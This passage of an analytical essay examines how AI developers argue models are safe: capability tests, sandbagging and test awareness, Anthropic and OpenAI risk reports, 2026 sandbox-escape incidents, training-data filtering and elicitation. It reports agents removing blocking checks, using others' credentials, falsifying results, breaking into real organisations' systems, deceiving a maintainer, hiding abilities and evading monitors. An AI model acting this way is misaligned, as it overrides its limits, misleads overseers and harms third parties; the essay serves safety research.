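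Mahran's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. Its proofs are short and use standard mathematics. How well exact partitions describe language models is more doubtful, because the distinctions these models make are often a matter of degree.

### What remains possible without certainty

A developer can accept all these theorems and still rely on an inability argument. The theorems show that tests cannot give certainty if a model conceals its capabilities perfectly, but a safety case needs only a well-supported estimate, and real concealment may be far from perfect.

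To see how much a failed test can still show, suppose testers initially think a model is as likely as not to have some dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test. A model with it fails with probability q, either because the testers elicited it badly or because it hid the ability. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

q / (1 + q).

If every capable model hides its ability perfectly, q is 1, the probability stays at 50%, and the test provides no evidence. If q is 0.2, the probability falls to about 17%, and if q is 0.02, to about 2%. Mahran's assumption of cooperation becomes a claim that q is small, which people can debate using evidence.

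Some evidence suggests that it is difficult for models to hide deliberate underperformance. Mahran cites an experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel, who told models to underperform while another AI model, the monitor, read their written reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that did lower a model's score, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models did not know about it and 16–36% when they did. Most models also became worse at underperforming when they tried to hide it. Because the models were told to underperform, the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would do so unprompted.

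Wu and colleagues also prove that testers can estimate a system's average failure rate without assuming anything about how it works inside, provided they draw their inputs at random from the same source as the requests it will receive in use. Estimating an average is easier than proving that failures never happen. But evaluation awareness threatens the estimate, because a model may detect small differences between the test inputs and real requests.

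A few tests can support a claim about every possible input when the system's structure makes each result informative about the rest. Wu and colleagues give the example of programs that report whether certain bits of the input contain an odd or even number of ones. If such a program reads the wrong bits, it gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss the error only about once in a million times. Nobody has found a comparable structure in large language models that would let testers rule out a dangerous ability.

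Barnett and Thiergart would probably say that developers don't know q either. Developers can't get it from the failed test, and a value measured on today's models may be too low for later ones that are better at hiding. Barnett and Thiergart still want developers to run tests, but they recommend setting red lines much lower than they would if tests were reliable. Crossing a red line would halt development until someone makes a principled case for safety. They expect commercial pressure against halting once a model crosses a line, including arguments that the science is too immature to justify it. They admit they have no adequate answer to what should replace tests as the main evidence of safety.

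### Looking inside the model

Mahran's result about perfect imitation applies to testers who watch the behaviour of an unchanged model. Testers with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model or add random noise to its weights, and experimenters have recovered hidden abilities in both ways. They can also use a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state as it processes an input.

A probe can reveal distinctions that don't show in the model's replies. Suppose that, in the model that separates all four solutions, the internal representation of *a* is (1, 0) and that of *b* is (1, 5). The model replies "a" to both, but a probe that reads the second number gets 0 for *a* and 5 for *b*, which proves that the model represents them differently.

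A probe that reads only the first number gets 1 both times, as it would if the model could not tell a from b. Mahran calls this merging. The probe gives the same reading for two different internal states, so its failure to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The evaluator who read only final answers had the same problem. A probe could prove absence only if it captured all the information in the internal state it reads, and even then only for that state. The model might hold the relevant information elsewhere.

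Srivastava reaches a more optimistic result by asking for an estimate instead of a proof. Suppose a probe tries to recognise the rare inputs on which a system becomes unsafe. It correctly flags a fraction α₁ of them and correctly passes a fraction α₀ of the others. Srivastava measures its quality as

γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

which is 0 for a guess and 1 for a perfect probe. The number of samples that suffice for a given accuracy grows with 1/γ². A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has a γ of 0.8. One that is right 60% of the time has a γ of 0.2 and needs 16 times as many samples.

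The rarity of unsafe inputs in the tests is no longer the obstacle, partly because Srivastava assumes testers can also sample inputs from real use. But the calculation corrects for the probe's mistakes, so testers need to know how often it makes them. To measure that, they need examples in which they already know whether the system is in its unsafe state. If they build those examples by planting a hidden behaviour in a model, they have to assume that the probe would work equally well on a hidden behaviour that arose by itself during training.

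## The view that observed conduct must carry part of the argument

The company in the example bought its office agent to edit records, so it can't argue that the agent is unable to delete them. If it trusts the agent with the customer database anyway, it must have some reason to think the agent won't delete them. Developers of the most capable models are in a similar position with far more serious harms. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cyberattack skills and its High threshold for biological and chemical ones, as the blogger thezvi reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI could hardly have argued that the model was unable to do harm, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

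### Why conduct counts

A limit on an AI system's abilities bounds the worst it could do, but its conduct is more direct evidence of what it will do. Any surgeon is able to kill a patient, so a hospital that required its surgeons to be unable to do so could not employ any. Hospitals let surgeons operate because of their training and their record.

Wide use also supplies far more cases than any test. It can expose rare failures, such as Clymer and colleagues' black swans, without anyone anticipating them. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and describes using a reasoning model to find them from users' responses.

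The drawback is that the developer learns of a failure only after it has happened, and only if someone notices. OpenAI has tried to get some of this evidence earlier by simulating deployment. It takes users' conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers compared the estimates from this method with how often models misbehaved after release. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, about half the estimates would fall between 2 and 4.5 in 10,000. The method cannot estimate rates below about 1 in 200,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure just below that rate would occur nearly 500 times daily.

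Real failures can also improve the tests. OpenAI paused internal use of one model after several incidents and built new tests from them. The company found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

A model's statements about itself are much weaker evidence. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that ask a language model to describe its values or its behaviour in a hypothetical scenario. Such tests examine the model without the tools it would have as an agent.

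### How Anthropic combined conduct and ability

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, is a detailed example of an argument that relies on conduct. It covers Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, which the company used heavily for its own coding and research. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic excluded deliberate misuse of the model by people. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

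The core of the argument is that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous aims that it pursues consistently across situations. Anthropic supports this with three claims:

- Models that Anthropic trains by its current methods are unlikely to have such aims. Earlier Claude models showed no warning signs in wide use, and the training tasks give little incentive to seek power.
- An alignment assessment found no evidence of such aims. It combined simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, outside tests and examination of the model's internals.
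- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from an assessment of this kind.

The assessment did find that the model occasionally sent unauthorised emails and sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic attributes most of this misconduct to overeagerness in completing assigned tasks. The company is less confident about dangerous behaviour that appears only in a narrow set of situations, because the testers may not have tried those situations.

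The assessment is worth little without the claim about hiding, which is a claim about ability. As with a failed test of ability, the value of a clean result depends on how easily a model with dangerous aims could have produced it. Anthropic gives no numbers, but suppose the chance of dangerous aims is 5% before the assessment. If the assessment would catch nine in ten models with such aims and never flags a harmless one, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If a model with such aims could hide them perfectly, the chance stays at 5%, however many scenarios the testers run.

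Evidence of good conduct therefore depends on a limit on the model's ability. This limit is narrower than those in the cyber template, since Anthropic has to show only that Opus 4.6 couldn't keep up a pretence throughout the assessment. Redwood Research makes the same point about alignment assessments in general. If models often know when they are being audited, and can then conceal their aims, a developer should not expect the audit to reveal those aims. In theory, developers could measure how well models evade detection and use the result to decide how far to trust the audit.

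### How good is the evidence for that limit?

Opus 4.6 still made simple mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident. Anthropic takes this as indirect evidence that the model is not reliable enough to hide an aim over a very large number of monitored interactions. In another test, Anthropic told the model to complete a suspicious side task without being noticed. The model succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing that a monitor could read, and 16% of the time when it could not reason in writing.

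Repeated attempts work against a model with a hidden aim, because it has to escape notice every time rather than succeed just once. If attempts were independent and every failure exposed the model, it would get through three attempts undetected only about 0.6% of the time.

Anthropic concedes that this test is not strong evidence. The company had no human scores for comparison and had not fine-tuned the model for the task, so the model might do better in other conditions. A second test of covert ability brought out so little of what the model could do that Anthropic had no confidence in the result.

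Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models it deliberately made misbehave. An automated audit identified the problem in 7 of 10 cases where researchers had instructed a model to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was a model that held back on research in a way that could pass for a lack of ability. In another exercise, researchers trained four models to be subtly misaligned, and the audit rated each one worse than its normal counterpart. These models were weaker than Opus 4.6, so the audits may work less well on it.

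At one point the argument comes close to being circular, because trust in the model's conduct depends on tests of its ability to hide dangerous aims, and trust in those tests depends partly on its disposition. A model with such aims would have a reason to fail the tests, so the tests rely on Mahran's assumption that the model cooperates. Anthropic accepts that sandbagging is harder to rule out here than on coding tasks, where it trained the model to do well. It still considers sandbagging unlikely, for the reasons in its first claim, which is about disposition.

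The argument isn't completely circular, because Anthropic's first claim has independent support from the model's training and the record of earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that this record has a weakness, since a model might do nothing suspicious for months to avoid discovery. But it thinks current models are very unlikely to develop such a strategy without visible failures along the way.

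For some harms, a developer has little choice but to rely on the model's disposition. Anthropic examines eight routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and rates how much various factors reduce the risk on each. It rates the model's lack of propensity as a strong factor on three routes and a moderate one on the other five, and never rates monitoring above moderate. On one of the three routes where lack of propensity is a strong factor, the model repeatedly does poor work on safety research. This would take frequent misconduct but hardly any skill, so a limit on the model's skill would not prevent it.

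### METR's review

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's argument in March 2026. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had not caught, which suggested there might be more. METR therefore thought a model with dangerous aims might be more likely to pass than Anthropic believed.

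METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. Conduct in real use thus offset some of METR's doubt about conduct in tests. How much this evidence should count depends on whether anyone would have noticed sabotage. Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage in outside use beyond what users and researchers chose to report. It also expected a substantial share of the risk to come from use inside the company, where models get powerful access earliest. Weeks of public use without major incidents are good evidence against frequent, conspicuous harm, but much weaker evidence against rare or hidden harm.

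### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk. It rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". On 14 August it published a Risk Report covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used that report to raise its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

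The order of the argument also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February began with expectations based on earlier models and training, then turned to the alignment assessment, as the Opus 4.6 report did. The August misalignment argument begins with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. This order makes sense because if a model could defeat oversight, most of what Anthropic has observed about its conduct would be in doubt. It also means the argument is likely to weaken as models improve, even if their conduct stays the same.

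Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes several limitations that Anthropic states. The methods for measuring how consistently models recognise tests are imperfect, so researchers may underestimate it. Models may also understand Anthropic's monitoring better than researchers believe, which would lower confidence that they can't exploit gaps in it.

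Anthropic also gives two reasons why a model might sandbag. A model with bad aims might underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A model might also underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly. If testers told such a model to deceive someone, its good disposition would make it look worse at deception than it is.

Anthropic responds by making tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal work, and by maintaining parallel lines of argument. These arguments add confidence only to the extent that they would fail independently. A model with strong covert abilities might get past the alignment assessment, the monitoring and the ability tests, and all three would then wrongly indicate that it is safe.

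### Conduct in tests and conduct in use

Evidence that models can recognise tests goes back at least to 2025. In a study described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The models mistook real use for tests more often than they mistook tests for real use.

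A model's ability to recognise tests matters for safety claims if it changes what the model does. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of a test, and less when researchers induced it. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% after it trained the model to reason about a set of rules against covert action. OpenAI warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might have confounded this result, so the fall may overstate the effect of the training.

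Findings like these suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, but Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measures whether an agent heeds a warning it comes across during a task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

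All six models had lower success rates in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning included a statement that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

The models' inferences about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The mistake is understandable, because attackers sometimes plant instructions in material that an agent will read, and a well-behaved agent should ignore them. An agent that mistook the warning for such an instruction would ignore it and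 fail the test.

The cases that confused a model might also have been harder, so these figures alone don't show that the belief caused the failure. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one both shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

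A model that adapts its conduct to what it thinks the testers want may therefore look safer than it is if it guesses correctly, and less safe if it guesses wrongly. A developer can't correct for this by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the largest gap among the six models was more than three times the smallest. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. Their study also concerns one kind of decision, so we can't infer from it how a model with a dangerous aim would behave.

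A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so the rate at which models mention being tested is only a lower limit on how often they recognise it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that reasoning about being tested may not stay visible in what models write, which is a reason to measure the ability to recognise tests separately. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured it in four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They looked for sabotage of safety research and also examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether the models tended to do so.

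### Fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing

*How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published on 3 December 2026, describes how the company combines several kinds of evidence about conduct. OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare models and to check whether known faults have returned. Models that scored better on the warning test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them even though its scores didn't reliably predict how often they would fail. But fixed tests cover only known faults, and newer models may treat a scenario as artificial even if the previous generation treated it as real.

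OpenAI also monitors models during training and in its own internal use, where unforeseen faults can appear. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. But a monitor may miss misconduct, and when a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI cannot see what the model would have done next. OpenAI's researchers also use models differently from most customers, so a model that behaves well internally may still misbehave in other settings.

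OpenAI uses adversarial auditing to look for faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. AI agents with a large amount of computing power search for misbehaviour, changing the task or the surroundings after each attempt. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often such behaviour occurs in real use.

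Adversarial auditors search for a model's disposition to misbehave, much as evaluators use elicitation to search for its capabilities. Either search can miss something, so an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model will never misbehave. OpenAI nevertheless plans to make these audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases, alongside tests and monitoring.

Outside reviewers are now examining OpenAI's evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, agreed in November 2026 to assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The last claim, like Anthropic's argument, sets a limit on what models can hide. That claim may be hard to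 defend for long because, as thezvi notes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning in some of OpenAI's own tests.

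## The view that limits should be built in rather than measured

The company can't show that its office agent is unable to delete the customer database, but it can take away the agent's permission to delete anything. The database will then reject every deletion command from the agent, whatever the agent's skill or aims and however a thief words the request. An auditor can check this limit by reading the list of permissions instead of sampling thousands of requests, because the database applies the same rule to all of them.

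The main argument for building limits in is that engineers can inspect a design, whereas testers can only sample a model's behaviour. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, safety cases in aerospace, rail and nuclear power rely on precise specifications, design checks and formal proofs for components that respond to the same input in the same way. AI developers, by contrast, discover most of a model's abilities only after training. People who favour built-in limits therefore put them where engineers do have control: in the system's permissions and surroundings, in the choice of training data, or in a mathematical description of what the system may do.

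### Restricting what a system can reach

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should have only the permissions their job requires. The office agent has to update customers' addresses, so it gets permission to edit only the record it is working on. Even if the company has 50,000 customers, one task can spoil at most one record, which the company can restore from a nightly backup. The company knows this without having to know anything about the agent's ability or disposition.

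Least privilege therefore protects against harms that take little skill, which can't be ruled out by arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause them. It also makes agents less useful, since an agent that can't send money can't pay invoices. When an agent needs powerful tools, developers can isolate it in a sandbox, a computer environment separated from their other systems and often from the internet. Developers rely heavily on sandboxes when they test models for cyberattack skills, because they switch off some of the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents in such tests had acted against real people or companies.

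### What happened in the 2026 tests

OpenAI's agents should have had no access to the public internet or to the company's internal infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they reached the internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code collections. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

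Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. The agents should have had no internet connection, and they were told that they had none and were in a simulation. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left a connection open. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The most serious case exposed a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

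Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The built-in limit was easier to verify than the models' behaviour, since checking the connection before the first run could have revealed the fault immediately, but nobody had verified it. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would resemble a human attacker's situation. Real people and organisations should have been off limits, but nothing enforced this, and the agents' instructions didn't mention it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get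 malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

### Why a barrier needs an estimate of ability

A sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable one. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

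The claim that an agent can't escape its sandbox is itself an inability argument, with escape as the harmful act. Clymer and colleagues' robber is harmless in jail only if he can't pick the lock. An auditor can inspect the lock, but she also needs to know how well the robber can pick locks.

As Anthropic points out, developers test a model before release because they don't yet know what it can do. But they have to choose a test environment before they have results, so it must be able to contain a more capable model than any they have measured. They could start from the previous model's results and add a safety margin, though a sudden jump in ability might exceed it. AISI now advises testers to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what it could do.

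Some restrictions depend much less on an agent's ability. A skilled agent might get past the password on a backup of the customer database, but it can't use commands to reach one on an unplugged disk in a locked drawer. It would have to persuade an employee to plug the disk in, or wait for someone to do so by mistake. Removing access therefore gives a firmer limit than guarding it, but the company also loses the benefits of that access.

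### Were the incidents faults of execution?

A defender of built-in limits can reply that we can learn little about well-built barriers from a badly built one. This reply fits the Anthropic incidents best, because the isolation Anthropic had promised its models did not exist. The incidents are therefore no evidence that a model would have escaped a proper sandbox. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment.

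The reply fits the OpenAI incident only in part. OpenAI made mistakes in execution, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to one of the cyber tests but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised service offline, then fixed the faults it had found before resuming the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got out because of a different, previously unknown flaw. Quicker action on the warnings might have prevented the breach, but an inspection for known flaws would not have found that one.

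In AISI's case, the network worked as intended. Errors in some tasks led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The mistake was to give them so much access, since they needed to download tools and AISI gave them the open internet. Someone who favours least privilege can count this as support. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

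Even where the reply applies, it supports the principle better than a particular safety case. A company relies on the barrier it actually has, so its safety case has to allow for the chance that someone has misconfigured that barrier.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Permissions and sandboxes restrict a model only while it runs under them. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without those restrictions. If the model never learned how to do something dangerous, it lacks that ability wherever it runs.

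In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to create this kind of limit by removing text related to biological threats before training. They flagged any document containing at least two keywords taken from a collection of relevant papers. The stronger version of their filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The weaker version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

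They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, on the same amount of text. They used multiple-choice questions about related biology as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original questions, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version, where the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

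O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models would stay ignorant by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word), more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid an added safeguard but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

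Filtering training data limits the knowledge a model stores, but the model can still use information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after training prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. Filtering also seems to work poorly on dispositions, such as a tendency to write abuse or to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because dispositions don't depend on precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents.

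Anyone who prefers inspection to measurement still has to rely on measurement here. An auditor can inspect the filter, but the evidence that the model stays ignorant is a series of failed attempts to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks set only a lower limit on the worst the model could do. They add that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands, and they expect a shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle for attackers.

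Later work has found both stronger filters and new weaknesses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The figure for document filtering was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, but larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover the missing ability. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with training that actively suppresses the unwanted knowledge, which made the knowledge harder to restore. It also tested only medical knowledge, in models with at most about a billion parameters.

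Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its target, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Results from filtering may not carry over to models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that people may still be able to recover harmful abilities from such models after filtering, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls the question open.

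Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that removing information can't by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it. Their simplest counterexample is a model with one adjustable number, a. The input X is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model's output is

Z = aX.

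The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The error on every example is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, which makes the model right every time. The released model had no information about the answer, but its structure made the answer easy to learn.

Rosati and colleagues also tested O'Brien and colleagues' models. They rewrote the filtered model's weights in a form that gives the same outputs, then trained it on some of the biology questions. After 293 updates, it scored 69.3% on those questions, against 58.5% for the filtered model in its original form and 68.9% for the unfiltered one. On held-out questions, the rewritten model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. Filtering may therefore still have some effect, but three runs of each model are too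 few to tell. Rosati and colleagues say their result limits what filtering can certify but does not show that filtering is useless.

### Proof in a modelled world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a safety specification, which states what must not happen, and a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then checks that the system meets the specification in that world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

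For the office agent, the specification might be that at least one copy of every customer record always exists. The world model would list the commands available to the agent and what each does to the database and its backup. The verifier would try to show that no sequence of commands, however long, destroys both copies. Testers could try only some of these sequences, but a proof would cover them all, including those that only a highly skilled saboteur would think of. As long as the world model is right, the company would not need to estimate the agent's ability.

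The main objection is that the world model may be wrong. Suppose the chance of a violation is at most ε if the world model is accurate, and the chance that it is inaccurate in some way that matters is δ. Then

P(violation) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the limit is about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly lower it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a world model that includes every effect relevant to the specification, not the whole world, and that errs on the side of caution where feasible. A specification about copies of records needs only a fairly simple model, but if the specification forbids all serious harm to the company, the model would have to include the employees whom the agent might persuade.

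Engineers write the world model down, so reviewers can look for errors in it, but the 2026 incidents suggest that reviewers would miss some. Before its review, Anthropic would have described its tests as having no internet connection, and any proof based on that description would have been valid but useless. OpenAI could not have included in its world model a flaw that nobody knew about. A more capable system is also more likely to find an action that the world model leaves out, so δ depends on the system's ability, and the company needs to estimate that ability after all.

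## Does elicitation reach the most a model can do?

Whether a company relies on its agent's weakness, its good record or strict permissions, it needs an estimate of the most the agent could do. That estimate comes from elicitation, the third step in Redwood Research's four-step procedure. If the testers stopped well short of the model's best performance, the developer will extrapolate too low a ceiling on risk from their results.

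### Standing in for an attacker and for the model itself

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One is to find out what a human adversary could get from the model by prompting it, retraining it or building tools around it. The other is to allow for the model itself, which may show a dangerous behaviour in use that the test did not bring out. In both cases the developer replaces an unknown person or model with one that is at least as dangerous.

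To stand in for a person who would misuse a model, a red team mostly needs enough labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model. For the office agent, a fraud specialist who spends a month trying to get a forged approval out of it can stand in for a thief who has one evening.

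A stand-in for the model is harder to get than one for a thief, because the developer has to build it rather than hire it. It must behave as badly in the test as the original might in use. If the office agent is sandbagging, the specialist's month of failed attempts may show what a thief could get from it, but not what it would do on its own with a real payment system.

### Two arguments that the testers got close

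To justify a claim that elicitation allowed for the model's own behaviour, a developer can prompt a helpful-only model. This is convenient, because one such model serves for tests of many abilities. Redwood Research breaks the argument into three claims:

- The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform. These include sandbagging, a lingering reluctance to do harm, and imitation of people, where the model answers as a human would instead of using the method that works best for it.
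- Helpful-only training removes most of them. It probably removes any habit that appears across many tasks, since the training will run into it. Reluctance should go if the developer includes some dangerous tasks.
- Whatever remains is unlikely. The main worry is sandbagging confined to the few tasks that matter most, which helpful-only training might never touch.

A developer can support the last claim by showing that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and that it doesn't fail easy questions while answering hard ones. Redwood Research thinks a sandbagging model's low scores would stand out if it underperformed on only a few tasks, and that if it underperformed on many, it would have to overcome the efforts of all the engineers trying to improve it. But low scores stand out only if someone knows what score to expect, and nobody knows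 that for unusual skills.

In 2025, Redwood Research did not think models were capable of such targeted sandbagging. Models now recognise many tests, so a developer would need newer evidence to claim that they still can't do it.

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself and then measure it on examples it has not seen. This argument also depends on three claims: a model that would underperform on the test examples also underperforms on the training examples, training penalises underperformance, and the penalty removes it.

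The claim about the examples can fail because there are too few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. The model sandbags on only one task, secret cooperation with another AI system, and that task is in the test set. The training therefore doesn't correct the sandbagging, and the low score on that task understates what the model can do.

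### Ordinary failures

Some writers worry that a model might deliberately interfere with its own training. Redwood Research is more concerned about "boring failures", which can happen without any ill intent.

Elicitation can fall short when the people writing demonstrations can't do the task as well as the model could, because their examples teach it to perform below its best. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of having it copy examples, has a similar problem when human graders can't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one. Developers can partly compensate for weak demonstrations by giving people more time, since a person can spend a week preparing an example of something an agent does in five minutes.

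Good demonstrations are also expensive, so there may be too few of them for the training to work. Even with plenty of demonstrations, the training may not correct a model that underperforms on only a handful of them, because those few add very little to the average error. This matters if success at a single task would be enough to cause harm.

A model's best strategy may also be one that no human would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts would lose a habit that works well for it. Reinforcement learning could preserve or discover such habits, but only if the model happens to try them, and there may be too many possible strategies to search.

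Finally, a model trained on shorter tasks might generalise to learning from its own experience over a month of work. If developers can't train on month-long tasks, they can't use training to elicit that ability.

### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that perform well on a task only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, the models perform about as well as a much weaker model. The researchers tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

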